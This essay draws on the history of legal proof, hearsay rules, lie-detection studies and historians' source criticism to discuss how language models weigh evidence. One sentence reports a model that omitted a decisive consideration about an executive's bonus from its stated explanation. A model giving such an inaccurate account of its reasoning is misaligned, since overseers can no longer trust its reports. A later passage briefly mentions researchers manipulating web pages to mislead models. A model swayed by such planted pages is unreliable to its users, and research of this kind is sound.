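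Adding quarter proofs together was partly sound, because the logarithms of likelihood ratios also add when the evidence is independent. Suppose that full proof raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 99%, which takes a combined ratio of 891. A half proof then has a ratio of about 30, the square root of 891, and a quarter proof has a ratio of about 5.5. One eyewitness, or the dagger and the goods together, would raise the probability from 10% to 77%. The mistake was to give every dagger the same value, whether a stranger was carrying it or the victim's son had just pulled it out of the body. The dagger and the goods may not be independent either, since anyone who planted one could have planted both.

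Voltaire mocked the system of half proofs by concluding that "there are half-innocent and half-guilty persons", in a passage quoted in The Rumpus' *True Detective* (2015). The joke is a little unfair because a half proof measures the strength of evidence, not the degree of guilt. But courts without full proof did sometimes impose a milder punishment instead of acquitting.

Historians disagree about how rigid the system was. Fraher (1989), in *Conviction According to Conscience*, describes the kind of case that law students in Bologna might have heard in 1275. Three respectable witnesses see Seius enter his enemy's shed with a drawn sword, hear a cry, and see him come out with blood on the blade, but none sees the killing. Thomas de Piperata, who taught law there, argued that a judge could convict when circumstantial evidence made guilt certain. Most jurists rejected this as a reading of Roman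 law, but many Italian cities passed statutes that gave magistrates this discretion.

In *Evaluation of Evidence*, Damaška argues that the rules of legal proof never made a judge impose death or maiming on the word of two eyewitnesses he disbelieved, because he first had to decide whether they were unimpeachable. But the rules could stop him from imposing those punishments on someone he was sure was guilty. Damaška calls this the negative effect of legal proof, and thinks well-chosen negative rules would still be useful today.

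This distinction helps in designing rules for models. "Accept whatever two newspapers report" is a positive rule, and two reprints of one wire story would satisfy it. "Do not state that a named person committed a crime on the word of one anonymous source" is a negative rule. It prevents one kind of bad answer without requiring the model to accept any claim. Even negative rules can be too strict, as Langbein's history shows. The Icelandic service that answered only from approved articles addressed fewer than half of the questions, and people who get no answer will probably turn to a less careful source.

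### Bentham and free evaluation

Jeremy Bentham wanted to abolish binding rules of evidence. Twining (2019) explains in *Bentham's Theory of Evidence* that Bentham thought any such rule would cover some cases it shouldn't and miss others it should. He would have replaced the rules with cautions, which advise judges about the weaknesses of different kinds of evidence but leave the decision to them. He rejected the argument that excluding evidence gives defendants a fair chance, calling it the fox-hunter's reason because a hunter gives the fox a head start for the sake of the sport.

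In France, the Revolution replaced legal proof with free evaluation. Under the criminal code of 1808, jurors had to decide only whether they had an inner conviction of guilt, and did not have to explain it. English law also moved toward Bentham's position, though slowly and mostly for other reasons. Twining finds almost no rules left in it about how much weight to give evidence, and regards English civil cases as close to what Bentham wanted.

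Free evaluation relies on people reasoning well without rules for weighing evidence. Lee (2025), in *The Pursuit of Truth and the Justification in Legal Fact-Finding*, argues that admitting more evidence need not bring a court closer to the truth, because the people who assess it have biases and limited abilities. Lee would pay more attention to whether a court can justify its findings. Continental systems have moved in that direction. According to Damaška, the French revolutionaries accepted an inscrutable conviction about the facts, but these systems now generally expect one that the judge can explain to others.

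Systems built around language models face the same choice. A search program that gives every peer-reviewed paper one fixed reliability score and every blog a lower one uses a tariff much like the medieval one. Twining saw a similar ranking of medical evidence on a screen at a doctor's surgery, with repeated randomised trials at the top and expert opinion near the bottom. It reminded him of an English treatise of 1754 whose ranking of evidence Bentham had attacked.

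A model that relies on what it learned in training is closer to a French juror of 1808, who did not have to explain his verdict, than to a tariff that gives each kind of evidence a fixed weight. The model can write out its reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced its answer. One model calculated how a decision would affect an executive's bonus but left this out of its explanation. A tariff is cruder, but anyone can read it and correct a bad number.

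Bentham's cautions are a promising middle course. Zhang and colleagues' general rule, a caution of this kind, made two models respond much more to track records but hardly affected the smallest one, so a caution works only if the model can act on it.

### Three ways to handle hearsay

The drafters of the US rules of evidence, whose notes the U.S. Government Publishing Office reprints, considered three options for how much freedom judges should have to weigh hearsay for themselves.

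The first was to admit all hearsay. A party could still call the original speaker, whose testimony would be more persuasive than a second-hand version. But the drafters were unwilling to let courts admit an unavailable speaker's statement without a particular reason to trust it. They also expected that the constitutional right to confront witnesses would still exclude much hearsay from criminal trials, which would leave civil and criminal cases with different law.

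Under the second option, the judge would weigh each statement's value as evidence against the risk of prejudice, the time required and the availability of better evidence. Parties would have to give notice of hearsay they planned to use, and judges could comment freely on its weight. The drafters rejected this option because it gave judges too much discretion. Rulings would be harder to predict, trials would be harder to prepare for, and pretrial procedure, already complicated, would become more so. They also quoted a scholar who thought it "altogether atypical, extraordinary" for a judge to exclude evidence because the judge did not believe it.

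They chose the third option, a general ban with a list of exceptions, although they knew the criticism that it is bulky and poor at separating good hearsay from bad. England did nearly the opposite in civil cases, admitting hearsay and giving judges a list of things to consider.

The drafters' stated objections to case-by-case weighing concerned the running of trials, not a risk of more wrong verdicts. Most of that concern doesn't apply when a model answers a question, since no opponent needs time to prepare. Predictability still matters, because users can't tell how much to trust a model's judgement if its assessment of a source changes with the order of the documents, as happens with some models. For a model that weighs evidence consistently, the English approach seems the better one to copy.

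### What exclusion is for

Excluding evidence also protects people. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors played the jury a recording of the defendant's wife talking to the police. She did not testify, so the defence could not question her. The state's highest court had upheld the conviction because it considered her statement trustworthy. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that the Constitution guarantees defendants the chance to test such statements by cross-examination, even when a judge considers them reliable.

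A model can't cross-examine anyone, but unlike a juror, it can often look for more evidence. Excluding hearsay gives the parties a reason to bring the original witness. A model with a search tool can look for the original source, so treating a second-hand report as a lead makes more sense than ignoring it. In the dam case, the wire story about the unnamed employee would be a reason to search for inspection records. If the search finds nothing, the story keeps the small weight it had before.

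Courts also have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is unclear, as Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*. Rules on the burden of proof settle which side loses when a fact remains unproven. A model answering a member of the public has no such duty. If the evidence leaves a 58% chance that the owner knew about the cracks, the model can report that the question is open. A model helping a judge would have to recognise when the evidence falls short of the legal standard. Linna and Linna doubt that models can do this reliably, because models are often overconfident.

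Fairness to the accused carries over in a weaker form. The owner can't question the people whose claims end up in a chatbot's answer, and may never learn that the answer exists. The owner's denial is almost worthless as evidence, so a model trained only for accuracy could leave it out, but a fair answer would include it. Linna and Linna would go further where an AI system's output affects a court case. They would let the parties examine and challenge the choice of model and the exact prompt, since small changes in wording can change the result.

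### How well jurors judge witnesses

One reason for excluding hearsay is the fear that jurors will believe too much of it. Experiments with mock jurors only partly support this fear. Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos reported in 1991 that adding hearsay to a simulated trial had little effect on verdicts, which depended much more on the strength of the other evidence. Peter Miene, Roger Park and Eugene Borgida found in 1992 that mock jurors gave hearsay much less weight than an eyewitness's testimony in court.

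The results differ when the original speaker is a child. Jonathan Golding and colleagues (1997) had people read summaries of a sexual assault trial in which either the child testified or an adult repeated what the child had said. Readers believed the adult to a considerable degree, which affected their verdicts. That may be sensible, since an adult can describe what a frightened child said soon after the event. These experiments measured whether people discount hearsay, not whether they discount it by the right amount, and they used volunteers whose decisions had no consequences.

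The evidence on demeanour is much worse for the courts. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they also mistook 39% of truths for lies. The likelihood ratio of a judgement that someone is lying is therefore

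*0.47 ÷ 0.39 = 1.2*

which would raise an even chance that the person is lying to only 55%. People did particularly badly when they could see the speakers but not hear them.

Most of these lies were told in laboratories, where little was at stake, and a guilty defendant may be more nervous than a student volunteer. But Bond and DePaulo also found that people who badly want to be believed, as innocent defendants presumably do, tend to look dishonest even when they are telling the truth.

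Linna and Linna list a witness's demeanour and non-verbal cues among the things a model can't get from a written transcript. On these figures, the model isn't missing much. Courts would be poor teachers here, and training a model to read faces the way jurors do could make its judgments worse. Losing cross-examination is probably more serious, because a good question can bring out new facts that someone can check.

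### Historians, students and fact-checkers

Historians' methods have done better in tests, at least on the kind of document they were made for. In 1991 the psychologist Sam Wineburg published a study in which eight historians and eight able high school students thought aloud as they read documents about the battle of Lexington, the first of the American Revolution. The historians checked who had written a document before reading it 98% of the time, while the students did so 31% of the time. The students tended to trust a school textbook, but the historians were suspicious of it and gave more credit to eyewitness accounts.

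Only half of the historians specialised in American history, which suggests that the habit carries over to unfamiliar periods. The study was very small, and it couldn't measure whether the habit leads to the truth, because nobody knows for certain who fired first at Lexington.

Wineburg and Sarah McGrew later tested how well ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated websites, in a study released in 2017 as *Lateral Reading*. One task was to compare articles on bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for US children's doctors, with more than 60,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a much smaller group that broke away after the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples.

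| Group | Judged the Academy's article more reliable |
|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 100% |
| Historians | 50% |
| Students | 20% |

The historians and students mostly stayed on each page and read it closely, noticing its logo, references and professional appearance. The fact-checkers left almost at once, opened new tabs and searched for what others had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. In another task, participants looked at a site about the minimum wage that came from a public relations firm with clients in the restaurant industry. Every fact-checker found the connection, but several historians and most students did not.

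The groups were small, so the percentages are rough, and the fact-checkers were doing something close to their daily work. Still, a gap this large between people who all care about sources needs an explanation. Close reading works well on an old letter because its author had no idea that a historian would examine it, whereas a website's owner knows that visitors will judge the site by its appearance and can design it accordingly. A website's claims about itself come from an interested party, so it makes sense to check other sources.

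Lateral reading therefore adds a step before the historian's usual questions. A model given only a few passages must read like the historians in that experiment. A website owner can exploit this, as Wan and colleagues showed by editing pages and testing earlier models on them. A media background check supplies the results of lateral reading in advance, and a model with a search tool could do the reading itself. Lateral reading fails if nobody reliable has written about the source, or if the source's owner also controls the sites that praise it.

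### Who gets believed

Rules about credibility have often favoured the powerful. When witnesses of otherwise equal credibility disagreed, the thirteenth-century church lawyer Tancred preferred the freeborn to the freed, the old to the young, the honoured to the humble, and men to women. Lee notes that jurists discussed how to decide when three men contradicted four women.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker called this kind of wrong testimonial injustice, which occurs when a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her main example is Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man on trial in 1930s Alabama for raping a white woman. The evidence strongly suggests that he is innocent, but prejudice keeps the jurors from taking his word over hers. They wrong him as a person who knows what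 happened, and they also misjudge the facts.

A model that weighs sources could repeat this on a large scale. The 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* generally ranked government agencies and newspapers above private people, even though all the sources were invented. If an inspectorate certified the dam as safe and one labourer posted that water was coming through the wall, this ranking would favour the inspectorate, which may be protecting itself. The ranking also reinforces itself if a system checks only the sources it already trusts, because the others cannot build a track record.

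But ignoring sources also treats people unequally, because it favours whoever can repeat themselves most. In the same study, every model abandoned the government agency's version when one social media user's table appeared twice. A company or a government that can fill 150 websites therefore has an advantage over a labourer who posts once.

A better answer to Fricker's objection is to judge people on more than their category. The labourer was standing at the wall, had nothing obvious to gain and described something anyone could check. If social media posts in general have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but posts by people who were demonstrably at the scene have a ratio of 9, a model that uses only the first figure undervalues the labourer's post merely because of where it appeared. But when nothing is known about a speaker except their category, the category's average may be the most accurate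 guess available, and an honest person in that category can still reasonably resent being judged by it.

### Old documents without their context

Learning from historians may also be hard for models because historians rely on much that is not in the document. Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich (2025), in *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science*, warn that models trained mainly on recent text may flatten the language and ideas of earlier periods. They argue that scholars in these fields need to develop their own tests for models.

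Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, ran a small test of this kind. They had GPT-5.5 label 200 random paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books for irony and six emotions, then compared its labels with their own. The labels for emotions matched 94% of the time. That figure overstates how well the model did, because most paragraphs lack any given emotion and "no" is usually a safe answer. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.69 overall and 0.60 for irony, out of a maximum of 1.

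Johansen and colleagues examined two of the disagreements as historians would. The first paragraph came from a letter by Thomas Forde, a supporter of the executed King Charles I. Forde wrote that Charles's enemies were now ready to put *Utinam viveres*, "if only you were living", on his statue. Romans had once written this on a statue of Brutus, who had driven out their kings, so Forde was mourning a king with a slogan against monarchy. GPT-5.5 detected anger and sadness but no irony.

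The second came from a 1647 pamphlet in which the witch-hunter Matthew Hopkins set out his critics' objections and answered them. The paragraph began with the end of one answer and ran on into the next objection, that courts were condemning poor people for ordinary warts and growths. GPT-5.5 labelled the passage as sad, while the researchers found anger and fear. The sadness belonged to the critics, and Hopkins went on to argue against them. When weighing sources, this is a worse mistake than missing a joke, because it credits a witness with his opponents' opinion.

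Johansen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. They could consult the whole book and modern scholarship about its author, while the model received only one paragraph, cut out by a program. Their labels could also be wrong, and they explained only two cases in detail. The test shows what can go wrong when a system gives a model isolated passages, as retrieval systems usually do. A model that received the entire pamphlet might well have identified the speaker.

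Their remedy is to have historians check a random sample. In one example, a simple program guessed the sex of 3,271 Stockholm taxpayers in 1920 from their first names. It mistook about a third of the women for men, so it put women's typical income 51% below men's when the true gap was 56%. The researchers used the correct sex for a random tenth of the taxpayers to estimate the program's errors, and their corrected estimate of the gap was 56%. Historians could check a sample of a model's judgements about sources this way and correct its average error across an entire archive. They would still have to read the engineer's note themselves to find out whether the model had judged it correctly.
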